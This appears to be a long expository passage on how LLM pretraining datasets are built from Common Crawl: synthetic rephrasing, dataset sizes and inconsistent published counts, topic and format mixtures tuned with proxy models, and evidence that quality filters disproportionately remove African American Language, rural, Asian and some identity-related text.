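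It is still unclear how much rewritten text to use. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of Common Crawl text and text from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. A mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone at large data budgets, while rephrased text alone brought no real advantage. A 70-billion-parameter rewriter produced no better training text than an 8-billion-parameter one. The web text in these mixtures was unfiltered, so rewriting may add less to a well-filtered dataset.

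Developers have since used generated text well beyond test scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for it, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text. If all of this text went in, language models generated more than 40% of the mix. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes experiments that trained a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination of prompt, rewriting model and source text. The best combination produced FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

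### The rewriting model's voice

A filter that rejects "Yeast makes gas so yeah bread rises" removes both the fact and its casual wording. A model prompted to rewrite the sentence in the style of Wikipedia might turn it into "Yeast produces gas, which causes bread to rise." This keeps the fact but loses the casual voice. That may be acceptable for a recipe or a repair tip, but a joke or a personal story can lose most of its point.

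Nguyen and colleagues measured one part of this effect by counting distinct pairs of neighboring words. In samples of equal length, original web text had the most, followed by REWIRE's text and then three kinds of rewritten text from Nemotron-CC. Kang and colleagues also found a slightly narrower vocabulary in rewritten text, but the wider vocabulary of raw web text did not by itself produce better models. Word counts can't show which styles are missing, because question-and-answer pairs could cover thousands of topics in the same even tone.

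Rewriting can also change the content. When a page was short or little more than a product listing, Llama often invented much of the new version, while it mostly paraphrased more substantial pages. *RePro* (2025) trains a rewriting model to stay faithful to its source using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs with the desired qualities. Even if a rewrite kept the facts, the rewriting model would still determine its style.

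NVIDIA released the original low-quality pages alongside their rewritten versions and labeled each part of the dataset, so developers can decide how much of the original wording to keep.

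## Size, sources and topics of the finished datasets

The finished datasets range from C4's 156 billion tokens to about 30 trillion in RedPajama-v2, nearly 200 times as many. Most of the document counts below come from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), a study of how training datasets represent African American Language. The other figures come from the datasets' developers or are derived from their figures. A dash marks a missing figure.

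| Dataset | Snapshots | Documents | Tokens (tokenizer) | Share kept | Common Crawl's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1 | 365 million | 156 billion | 33% of English documents | 100% |
| RefinedWeb, public release | – | 968 million | 600 billion | 12% of the full dataset's tokens | 100% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 84 | 20.8 billion | about 30 trillion | – | 100% |
| Dolma | – | 2.5 billion | 3 trillion | – | 78% of documents |
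| FineWeb | 96 | 48.6 billion (doubtful) | 15 trillion (GPT-2) | 42% of the tokens that passed basic filters | 100% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 96 | 1.8 billion | 1.3 trillion (GPT-2) | 9% of FineWeb's tokens | 100% |
| DCLM-Baseline | – | 3.2 billion | 3.8 trillion (GPT-NeoX) | 1.6% of tokens | 100% |
| Nemotron-CC | 99 | – | 4.4 trillion, plus 1.9 trillion rewritten | – | 100% |
| Dolma 3, web pool | 104 | 9.67 billion | 8.14 trillion | 3.8% of documents | 100% |
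| Dolma 3, training mix | 104 | 3.87 billion | 5.93 trillion | – | 76% of tokens |
| Atlantic-CC | – | – | 17.1 trillion | – | 100% |

The percentages in the "share kept" column are measured from different starting points, so they can't be used to rank the recipes by strictness. Common Crawl's share of a dataset depends on whether it is measured in tokens or documents. In Dolma 3's training mix, it is 76% of the tokens but 81% of the documents.

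### Why published counts conflict

FineWeb's count of 48.6 billion documents is the least plausible number in the table. It implies an average of about 310 tokens per document, compared with 620 for RefinedWeb, which used the same extraction tool and similar rules. This is a guess, but the count may include every document twice, because Hugging Face offers FineWeb both whole and as separate snapshots. Halving the count gives an average of about 617 tokens, almost the same as RefinedWeb's.

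Deas and colleagues also describe their counts as unique documents, which cannot be right for FineWeb. Hugging Face removed copies only within each snapshot, so a page that Common Crawl captured unchanged in 40 snapshots can appear in FineWeb 40 times. Penedo and colleagues kept five times as many tokens this way as they did when they removed copies across all snapshots. But repeated captures raise both the document and token counts, so they do not explain the low average.

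Some published figures describe only part of a dataset. The RefinedWeb team produced about five trillion tokens and released 600 billion of them. Together AI says RedPajama-v2 has more than 100 billion documents in total, so the 20.8 billion must be those left after it removed duplicates from a selected part.

Datasets also grow after their papers appear. Hugging Face kept adding snapshots to FineWeb, and by 2025 the dataset page listed its size as more than 18.5 trillion tokens.

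A few of the published numbers look like errors or estimates. Deas and colleagues list 968 million documents for both RefinedWeb and the first RedPajama, which are quite different datasets. *Olmo 3* reports the document counts for its training mix as unique documents, but it lists 526 million code files in the mix and only 167 million in the pool the mix was drawn from. The mix counts must include repeated copies, so the mix probably has fewer distinct web pages than the 3.15 billion reported.

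### What early studies found inside

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the most thorough early inventory, counted C4's tokens by website. Google's patent site supplied the most, ahead of Wikipedia, and large newspapers were also near the top. C4 draws on millions of sites, so even the patent site supplied well under 1% of the tokens.

Some patents in C4 come from countries that require applicants to file in a language other than English, so Google's English text for them is machine translation. Older patents contain errors from software that converted scanned pages to text. C4's rules could not filter out this text, because it has full sentences and normal punctuation.

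The same team estimated when pages were written by looking up their first appearance in the Internet Archive. About 92% of a large sample dated from the decade before the 2019 crawl, with a long tail of older pages. The Archive may first capture a page years after it was written, so the pages are probably somewhat older than estimated.

In *What's In My Big Data?* (2024), Elazar and colleagues built a tool that counts and searches for text across whole datasets, and applied it to ten of them, including C4 and The Pile. They found that about half of the documents in the first RedPajama were duplicates. They also found personal information, toxic language and test questions from well-known benchmarks. Few developers would now train on these datasets alone, but C4 remains part of several later mixes.

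Readers can learn little about a modern dataset from a list of its top sites. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer in a sample of 200 billion tokens. Because there were too many sites to review one by one, they sorted the pages by subject and type instead.

### Topics and formats

WebOrganizer gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is what the page is about, such as health, politics or software development. The format is the kind of page, such as a personal blog, a product page or a tutorial. A recipe, for example, has the topic "food and dining" and the format "tutorial".

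The team wrote the categories by hand, tested them on sample pages with Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, and revised them when the model's choice was uncertain. For this reason, the team merged comment sections and discussion forums into one format. Labeling all 200 billion tokens with the large model would have cost too much, so the team trained two 140-million-parameter models, one for topics and one for formats. It trained them first on a million labels from a cheaper model, then on 80,000 from Llama 3.1 405B.

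The topic model agreed with the large model on 93.5% of test pages and the format model on 91.8%. These figures cover only pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, which were 86% of pages for topics and 79% for formats. Accuracy is probably lower on the remaining pages, which several labels might fit.

Topic and format are almost independent, apart from pairs such as software development and documentation. The team also tried automatic clustering, which groups pages with similar numerical representations. The clusters matched the topics fairly well but hardly reflected the formats. A developer using clusters can therefore balance science against sports but will have trouble separating a sports forum from a sports encyclopedia.

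### How quality filters change the mix

Wettig and colleagues used these labels to measure how a quality classifier changes the mix of topics in a dataset. They started with 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had passed RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication, then kept the 30 billion that scored highest, once using FineWeb-Edu's classifier and once using DCLM's. The last column gives topic shares for the full DCLM-Baseline, calculated from counts in *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026).

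| Topic | Before quality filtering | Top pages, FineWeb-Edu classifier | Top pages, DCLM classifier | Full DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
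| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The last two columns agree closely, so the small experiment predicts the composition of the real dataset well. Chen and colleagues' counts for DCLM-Baseline add up to exactly 5 trillion tokens, not the dataset's 3.8 trillion. They probably scaled up a sample, in which case the shares are reliable but the totals are not.

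FineWeb-Edu's classifier changes the subjects far more than DCLM's. It nearly quadruples the share of science and history and removes most entertainment, games, sports and fashion. DCLM's classifier keeps entertainment and raises the share of games, although it cuts sports by about half. The two classifiers also favor different kinds of page:

| Format | Before quality filtering | Top pages, FineWeb-Edu classifier | Top pages, DCLM classifier |
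|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

DCLM's reference set includes answers from a Reddit forum, which may be why the share of comment sections grows so much. News articles fall to less than half their earlier share, which is harder to explain because most news is competently written. Perhaps news reads unlike both chatbot answers and forum explanations.

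These shifts raise the question of whether a quality classifier finds better pages or just more pages on subjects that benchmarks cover. To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues copied each classifier's mix of topics and formats but drew pages at random within each group. They then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each:

| Training text | Average on nine benchmarks |
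|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mix | 53.8 |
| DCLM classifier | 55.1 |
| Random pages in DCLM's mix | 52.8 |

On these benchmarks, changing the mix of subjects and formats alone gives 84% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's gain but only about 35% of the DCLM classifier's. More of the DCLM classifier's gain therefore comes from selecting particular pages within each group, though the experiment does not show whether those pages are better written, more like test questions, or both.

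### Choosing a mix for a purpose

If the mix accounts for much of the gain, a developer can set it directly. For each set of labels, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different random mixes. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a benchmark result from a mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted result.

The best mix depended heavily on the benchmark. For MMLU, which consists of exam questions, the method raised science and technology from 4.1% to 26.3% of the text. For HellaSwag, which is about everyday scenes, it lowered science and technology to 2.3%, nearly tripled the share of home and hobbies, and raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%.

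For a mix that targets both tests, the team multiplied the best topic shares by the best format shares. Science made up 25.5% of the topic mix and academic writing 16.9% of the format mix, so academic writing about science made up about 4.3% of the combined mix. Multiplying works because topic and format are nearly independent, and it avoids estimating a separate share for each of the 576 combinations.

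The new mix raised the average from 51.6 to 54.6 without any quality classifier, slightly above the average for FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Combining the mix with a classifier raised the average further, to 56.2 with FineWeb-Edu's and 56.1 with DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's classifier had lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 56.0, but with the mix the score was 62.5.

### How the Olmo team set its topic shares

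The Olmo team used a similar method to choose its models' training data. Chen and colleagues describe the method in detail, and *Olmo 3* describes how the team applied it to Dolma 3.

1. The team divides the text into groups, such as the 24 WebOrganizer topics.
2. It trains many small models, called proxies, each on a different random mix. The proxies have 30 million parameters and train on 3 billion tokens.
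3. It measures each proxy's bits per byte on a set of tests. This is the same measure that Liang used, but here it applies to the correct answers.
4. For each test, it fits a formula that predicts the result from the mix.
5. It looks for the mix with the lowest predicted average, while limiting how often training may repeat any group.

The formula for a test is

predicted bits per byte = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

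Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m groups, which add up to 1, and c is a lower limit for every mix. If a group's weight a is negative, more text from that group improves the test result.

Suppose there are two groups of text, science and entertainment, and two tests, science and trivia, with a floor of 0.5. On the science test, science text has a weight of −1 and entertainment text a weight of 0.2. On the trivia test, entertainment text has a weight of −1 and science text a weight of 0.2.

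| Share of science text | Science test | Trivia test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.58 | 1.25 |

An even split gives the best average. If the developers add a second science test with the same weights, the averages become 1.36, 1.17 and 1.14, and the mix with 90% science is best. The best mix therefore depends on which tests the developers choose.

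This matters for Olmo 3 because half of the 52 tests that Chen and colleagues list are in mathematics or programming. Seventeen of the 52 are the same set of problems in different programming languages, and each counts separately in the average. A procedure that minimizes this average will favor technical text. *Olmo 3* reports that changing the emphasis of the tests changes the mix.

For web text, the learned mix gave much more weight to software development and to science, mathematics and technology. With this mix, models with one billion parameters improved by 0.056 bits per byte on average, and by 0.209 on the test that gained most. They did worse on 13 of 54 tests, by at most 0.035. The procedure picks its mix to do well on such tests, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement in abilities the tests don't cover.

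The small proxies are a reasonable guide to somewhat larger models. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.90 between the results of 30-million-parameter proxies and those of one-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixes. The correlation fell to 0.73 with one-million-parameter proxies. Applying the ranking to the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, is a much longer extrapolation. The Olmo 3 team also learned the web topic shares on DCLM-Baseline, before its own web pool was ready, and expected them to transfer.

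### Limits on repetition

The best predicted mix often asks for more text than exists. Chen and colleagues therefore cap each group's share:

share of group j ≤ k × (tokens available in group j) / (tokens needed for training)

The number k is the most times that training may repeat the group on average. In one of their experiments, k was 4 and the training run needed one trillion tokens. FineMath, the collection of math pages from Common Crawl, has 34.1 billion tokens, so its share was capped at 13.6%. The learned mix reached that cap, up from 0.5% in the unadjusted data. The share was therefore limited by the supply of math text and would probably have been higher without the cap.

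A longer training run leaves less room to choose. The best mixes improved average bits per byte by about 12% over the unadjusted data for the one-trillion-token target, but by only 7% for a target of six trillion. Dolma 3 is close to the larger target. Its final proportions show where the team nevertheless departed from the supply:

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the training mix | Mix divided by pool |
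|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| FineMath | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

The mix repeats code and math several times but includes about half of the available web pages. Counting FineMath, Common Crawl makes up 78.7% of the mix. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04%, whereas OpenAI deliberately repeated it in GPT-3's training data.

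The value of one group can depend on which others are present. In the one-trillion-token experiment, which also included 15 programming languages, Python code rose from 0.3% to 7.2% of the mix, while web pages about software development fell from 3.6% to 1.9%. Such pages had gained share when web text was the only source. Presumably the model learns much of what the tests measure from the code itself, so pages that discuss code become less useful.

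Because of this interaction, updates take a lot of computation, since in principle any new dataset changes the best share of every old one. The Olmo team reduces the work by treating the existing mix as a single group. If three groups have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the team finds that a new source should supply 60% of the text, the old groups shrink to 10%, 10% and 20%. Over five rounds of changes, which ended with 64 groups, this method took 216 proxy runs instead of 832 and kept 95% of the improvement from recalculating everything each time.

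### Marin's Datakit

For its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin reused the training-data mix centered on Nemotron-CC that had worked for its 8-billion-parameter model. Marin's newer system, Datakit, learns the mix from experiments on the 25.25 trillion tokens that the team assembled from 152 open datasets.

Held says that Ai2, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and the HPLT consortium produced most of the data. The rest comes from many smaller collections, including scientific papers, books, mathematics problems and illustrations written as code. The largest collection is nearly 100 million times the size of the smallest. Many of the large ones draw on Common Crawl. The team removed duplicates that made up 12% of the documents but only 8% of the tokens.

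An automatic method produced Datakit's 40 topics by grouping similar documents, without predefined categories. Judging by Wettig and colleagues' results, such groups probably reflect subject more than format. Datakit's team sets quality thresholds separately for code, prose and mathematics, because a single scale would compare proofs with essays.

The 200 groups of topic and quality make Marin's approach more flexible than the Olmo team's. For Dolma 3, the Olmo team used experiments to set each topic's share, then used a separate curve for each topic to set how often to repeat documents of each quality, up to seven copies. Datakit weights each combination of topic and quality separately, so experiments can in principle favor mediocre software discussions over excellent celebrity news. Held also thinks low-quality text has some use, since a finished model will have to deal with messy writing.

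More weights require more experiments. Chen and colleagues recommend at least three proxy runs per group, plus three, which would be 603 for 200 groups. Marin ran just over 1,000. However, Chen and colleagues based their rule on tests with at most 24 groups, and Marin has far more groups, many of them much smaller. Marin has published the data from its proxy runs, so other researchers can fit their own formulas and check how much the recommended mix depends on the formula or benchmark.

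## Which varieties of English the filters remove

Two pages on the same topic can be in different varieties of English, and a filter may keep one and drop the other. This is hard to measure because few web pages state who wrote them. Researchers have to guess a page's variety from its wording or find out where its author lives.

Most of the evidence concerns African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans use. Some studies call it African American English. Its grammar differs from mainstream English in regular ways. For example, a speaker can leave out "is", as in "he running", or use "be" for a habit, as in "he be driving".

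### C4's word list

C4's word list drops a page for a single banned word. Its compilers originally wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares C4 with a version made without the list:

| | Without the word list | With the word list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |

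The removed pages average about 1,400 tokens, compared with 427 for the remaining pages, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a banned word.

To see whose English the list removes, the team used a dialect detector that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues trained in 2016 using 60 million tweets with known locations, along with US census data on race and ethnicity. The detector estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four categories, and the team assigned each document to the most likely one.

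| Category | Share of documents that the word list removes |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Deas and colleagues later ran the same detector on both versions, and their counts imply a loss of 37% for African American Language. The gap between the groups is large by either count. But even without the word list, the detector assigned only 0.11% of documents to African American Language, compared with 0.07% with it. Most of the scarcity therefore has other causes, such as C4's other rules, which pages the crawler collects and what people publish on the web.

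The list also removes a lot of text unrelated to sex or insults. The C4 team sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

Among mentions of identity, the list was most likely to remove those of sexual orientation, followed by race and ethnicity. The team read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones harmless, including several about same-sex marriage and dating.

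### How often the detector is right

The dialect figures depend on the accuracy of the detector, which was trained on tweets and may not work on web pages. Deas and colleagues tested it with three annotators who are native speakers of African American Language and have studied linguistics or computational linguistics. The annotators made 1,054 judgments of texts the detector had labeled as African American Language.

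| Detector's probability | Texts in C4 | Share in which annotators found features of the variety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector is wrong more often than right in every row, and it does worst when it is most confident. The 23% comes from only about 100 judgments, so it could be off by eight points either way, but the trend holds throughout the table. Deas and colleagues suspect that the detector reacts to single words. It was trained on tweets, and it mistakes lists of search terms and names of artists, such as Lil Wayne, for African American Language.

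Weighted by the number of texts in each row, about 42% of the texts with a probability above 0.5 had features of the variety. These rows hold only 60,204 of the 280,604 texts that the detector labeled in C4. The detector gave the rest the label because it was the most likely of the four, and the most likely label can have a probability just above 0.25. The annotators judged none of these remaining texts.

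Nobody has measured how much genuine African American Language the detector misses. For example, a long page in mainstream English with some dialogue in African American Language would probably get the mainstream label.

The detector's errors probably do not fully explain the C4 result. If keyword spam tends to contain banned words, the list could remove 42% of the labeled texts but a much smaller share of the real African American Language. In the annotated sample, however, African American Language was more common among the texts that the list removes than among those it keeps. Deas and colleagues also used a second program that looks for 17 grammatical constructions instead of vocabulary, and all 17 were rarer in C4 than in the version without the list. The construction without "is" was the most common one before the list was applied and much less prominent afterward, so the list also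 changes which features of the variety appear in the training data.

### Twelve datasets and sixteen filters

With the detector's weaknesses in mind, its counts are still useful for comparing datasets. Deas and colleagues applied it to 12 of them, using samples for the four largest:

| Dataset | Documents labeled African American Language, per million |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 100 |
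| FineWeb | 300 |
| C4 | 700 |
| RefinedWeb | 1,200 |
| Dolma | 1,200 |
| RedPajama-v2 | 1,800 |

Recipes that filter more strictly generally have lower shares. RedPajama-v2, which leaves most filtering to its users, has the highest share, 0.18%, and FineWeb-Edu has the lowest, 0.0009%. The RedPajama-v2 figure is uncertain. Deas and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, but they found 684,099 labeled texts in a sample of 176 million, which is 0.39%. They may have averaged the shares of separate files instead of pooling them.

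The comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu is the most informative, because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. The share of labeled pages falls from about 0.028% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so a labeled page was about 30 times less likely than the average FineWeb page to pass the educational classifier. The word list lowered the share in C4 by about a third. By this measure, a strict quality classifier removes far more than the word list, which critics have concentrated on. Some of this removal is expected, since song lyrics and lists of artists have little educational value.

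Deas and colleagues also compare these shares with the number of speakers: about 80% of African Americans, or roughly 10% of Americans, speak African American Language, but it makes up less than 0.2% of documents in every dataset. This comparison exaggerates the effect of filtering. Many people who speak the variety at home write in mainstream English, especially on business or news sites, so even an unfiltered archive would fall far short of 10%.

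To test filters directly, the team took 235,490 texts from RedPajama-v2 to which the detector gave a probability of at least 0.8 for African American Language, and the same number with at least 0.8 for White-aligned English. The team scored both sets with 16 filters, including an English check, toxicity classifiers, and the quality classifiers of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language set a lower average score.

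The experiment shows that most filters disfavor the texts the detector picks out, which is not quite the same as disfavoring the variety. In C4, annotators confirmed only 23% to 31% of texts in this range, so the set probably contains many keyword lists, which a good filter should reject. Its texts are also shorter on average, at 510 words against 785.

A second test avoided the detector's mistakes by using text from known sources. The team scored conversation transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters rated the transcripts above the other two sources, and 12 rated tweets above lyrics. But the team did not score mainstream conversations, tweets and lyrics for comparison, so the test can't show whether a filter penalizes dialect within the same kind of text. Scoring the same passages in both varieties would test this.

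### School newspapers and GPT-3's classifier

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier, which favors pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, without trying to detect dialect. The articles share a genre, but the schools are in different kinds of areas, which census data describe.

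A regression on 968 schools estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The scores here run from 0 to 100.

| Difference between schools | Change in the average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 10 points more adults with a college degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

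Each effect is small, but they add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between two hypothetical schools. The first has 2,000 students and is in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000. The second has 500 students and is in a county that is 70% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000.

GPT-3's random draw would widen such a gap. Under its formula, an article with a score of 0.41 has a 1.5% chance of staying in the dataset, nearly twice the 0.8% chance for an article with a score of 0.30. These scores are only illustrative, since Gururangan and colleagues report averages per school.

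All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject could explain some of the rest. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. The regression on schools does not control for subject, so if students at large urban schools write more about national politics, part of the gap is due to subject.

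An opinion piece with "I", "we" or "you" in it also scored about 5 points lower than one without, other things being equal, so a teenager's personal column starts at a disadvantage whatever county it comes from. Doubling a piece's length added 9 points.

The team also checked the scores against other ideas of quality:

- Articles from news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy scored about the same.
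- Among 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers, the classifier's scores were only weakly related to the examiners' (correlation 0.12). The question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored much higher than essays on traveling in groups, which invite personal stories.
- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and nonfiction, and even lower than fan fiction.

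The newspapers are not a random sample, because the team could collect only those that used one website template. The neighborhood data describe a school's surroundings rather than the students who wrote the articles. The study gives good evidence that the filter favors newspapers from urban, educated areas, but much weaker evidence that dialect is the cause.

### Where websites come from

Place of origin is easier to study worldwide than dialect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* located the servers of 175,000 pages from C4 and found 51.3% in the United States. For every 100 pages hosted there, 3.4 were hosted in India, 0.1 in the Philippines, 0.06 in Pakistan and 0.03 in Nigeria, all countries with tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a poor guide to where authors are, though, because many sites are hosted abroad.

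*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses what website owners write about themselves. It covers 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, and includes one other random page from each. Software extracted each site's topic and country, and whether an individual or an organization ran it. India was the third most common country, after the United States and the United Kingdom.

The team ran ten filters on the sampled pages: five quality scorers based on reference sets, Gopher's rules and four language identifiers. Gopher's rules removed these shares:

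| Group | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| Fashion | 47% |
| Furniture and jewelry | 42% |
| Law | 19% |
| Eastern Asia | 31% |
| Southern Asia | 30% |
| Northern America | 26% |
| Northern Europe | 26% |
| Organizations | 28.3% |
| Individuals | 25.9% |

Removal rates differ by up to 28 points between topics and by up to 5 between regions. When Lucy and colleagues compared these factors in a regression, topic generally had the strongest influence, especially on the quality classifiers. Fashion and furniture pages often consist of product names around pictures, so they contain little text that would pass a rule-based filter.

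The team had expected organizations' pages to do better, because organizations can pay editors, but individuals' pages did better under every filter (last two rows). Organizations run more online shops, and their pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. With topic held fixed, individuals' pages kept their advantage under every filter except a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites.

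The quality classifiers also favored some occupations. Lucy and colleagues tested the same rebuilt GPT-3 classifier on pages from people who named their job. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. Pages from people in more prestigious jobs tended to score slightly higher. News and books make up much of the reference set, which gives journalists an advantage.

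All four language identifiers gave pages from Asia the lowest scores of any continental region, even with topic, page length and type of owner held fixed. In a simulated filter, the identifier CLD2 removed Eastern Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European ones. Some of that gap is due to topic, since 29% of Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about equipment and product quality.

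Lucy and colleagues found two reasons for the low scores. An identifier can mistake English for another language when a paragraph contains many foreign names or brands. Other pages mix languages, for example when a company prints its English text beside a Chinese translation. Regions with more non-English paragraphs had lower scores under all the identifiers. Scoring each line, as OSCAR's pipeline does, would keep much of the English on mixed pages.

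The size of the loss in actual datasets is uncertain. The team aimed to have each scoring filter remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, regardless of the thresholds developers use, but ties in CLD2's scores reduced its share to 5.2%. Developers may filter more loosely or strictly than this, and they apply several filters in a row. The study also included only pages that had already passed a fastText check for English, so the worst-scoring pages were missing.

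The study also compares pages by where they come from, not by which variety of English they use. A page from Singapore or Lagos may be in formal English that would be unremarkable in London. The lower score for English from Asia therefore shows a disadvantage, but not how filters treat the grammar of Singapore or Nigerian English. Detectors for American dialects help little with that question. Annotators found that some texts labeled African American Language were in other varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole. One of the hip hop lyrics that Deas and colleagues quote, beginning "You go dey hear", appears to be Nigerian Pidgin.

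### Removals that developers want

A developer could reply that a filter is supposed to remove much of this text. Keyword lists are spam in any dialect. Lyrics are an unusual sample of how people talk, and their owners may object to their use. Some supposed African American Language is imitation, and a model trained on it would learn a caricature.

The C4 texts offer some support for this view. Annotators found features of African American Language in some of them and judged 51% of those unlikely to be written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human. Others were forum posts that exaggerated the dialect, or text from company accounts with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the labeled documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a hip hop lyric, though runs of that length can sometimes match by chance.

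The word list does remove some of the worst material. In the sample without the list, three annotators judged 48.1% of the texts inappropriate for a model to write, compared with 28.9% in C4 itself. For harmful stereotypes, the shares were 40.7% and 24.5%. But these percentages reflect separate opinions, because the annotators hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes.

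The list is also easy to evade. Many of the offensive texts left in C4 contain a banned word written with asterisks or an odd spelling. If the word is spelled normally, the filter removes the whole page, even when the word is a reclaimed slur used among friends.

Developers face a similar problem with filters that target harmful text about people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 snapshot. They looked up the people whom the documents mention in a database with gender and origin, and counted the mentions that seven filters removed. Four of the filters gave these results for people of Western origin:

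| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed text mentioning women at higher rates, and the quality classifiers removed text mentioning men at higher rates. The same was true of people with origins in formerly colonized countries. The higher removal rate for women is partly deliberate, since pornographic actor was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. The study covers only people well known enough to be in the database, and it counts who appears in a text, not who wrote it.

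Quality classifiers cannot replace a toxicity filter. The classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences in the test, but 69% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the Wikipedia classifier also kept a larger share of the flagged sentences (at least 90%) than of all sentences (85%). A developer who replaces the word list with a quality score would therefore keep most of the abusive text and could still lose most of the text in dialect.

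Removal is easiest to justify when a filter can separate spam and imitation from ordinary writing, but none of the tested filters was built to do that. C4 may have little ordinary writing in African American Language left to protect. If the annotators' rates for texts above 0.5 held for all 280,604 labeled texts in C4, fewer than 60,000 of its 365 million documents would be African American Language by likely native speakers, not counting any the detector missed.

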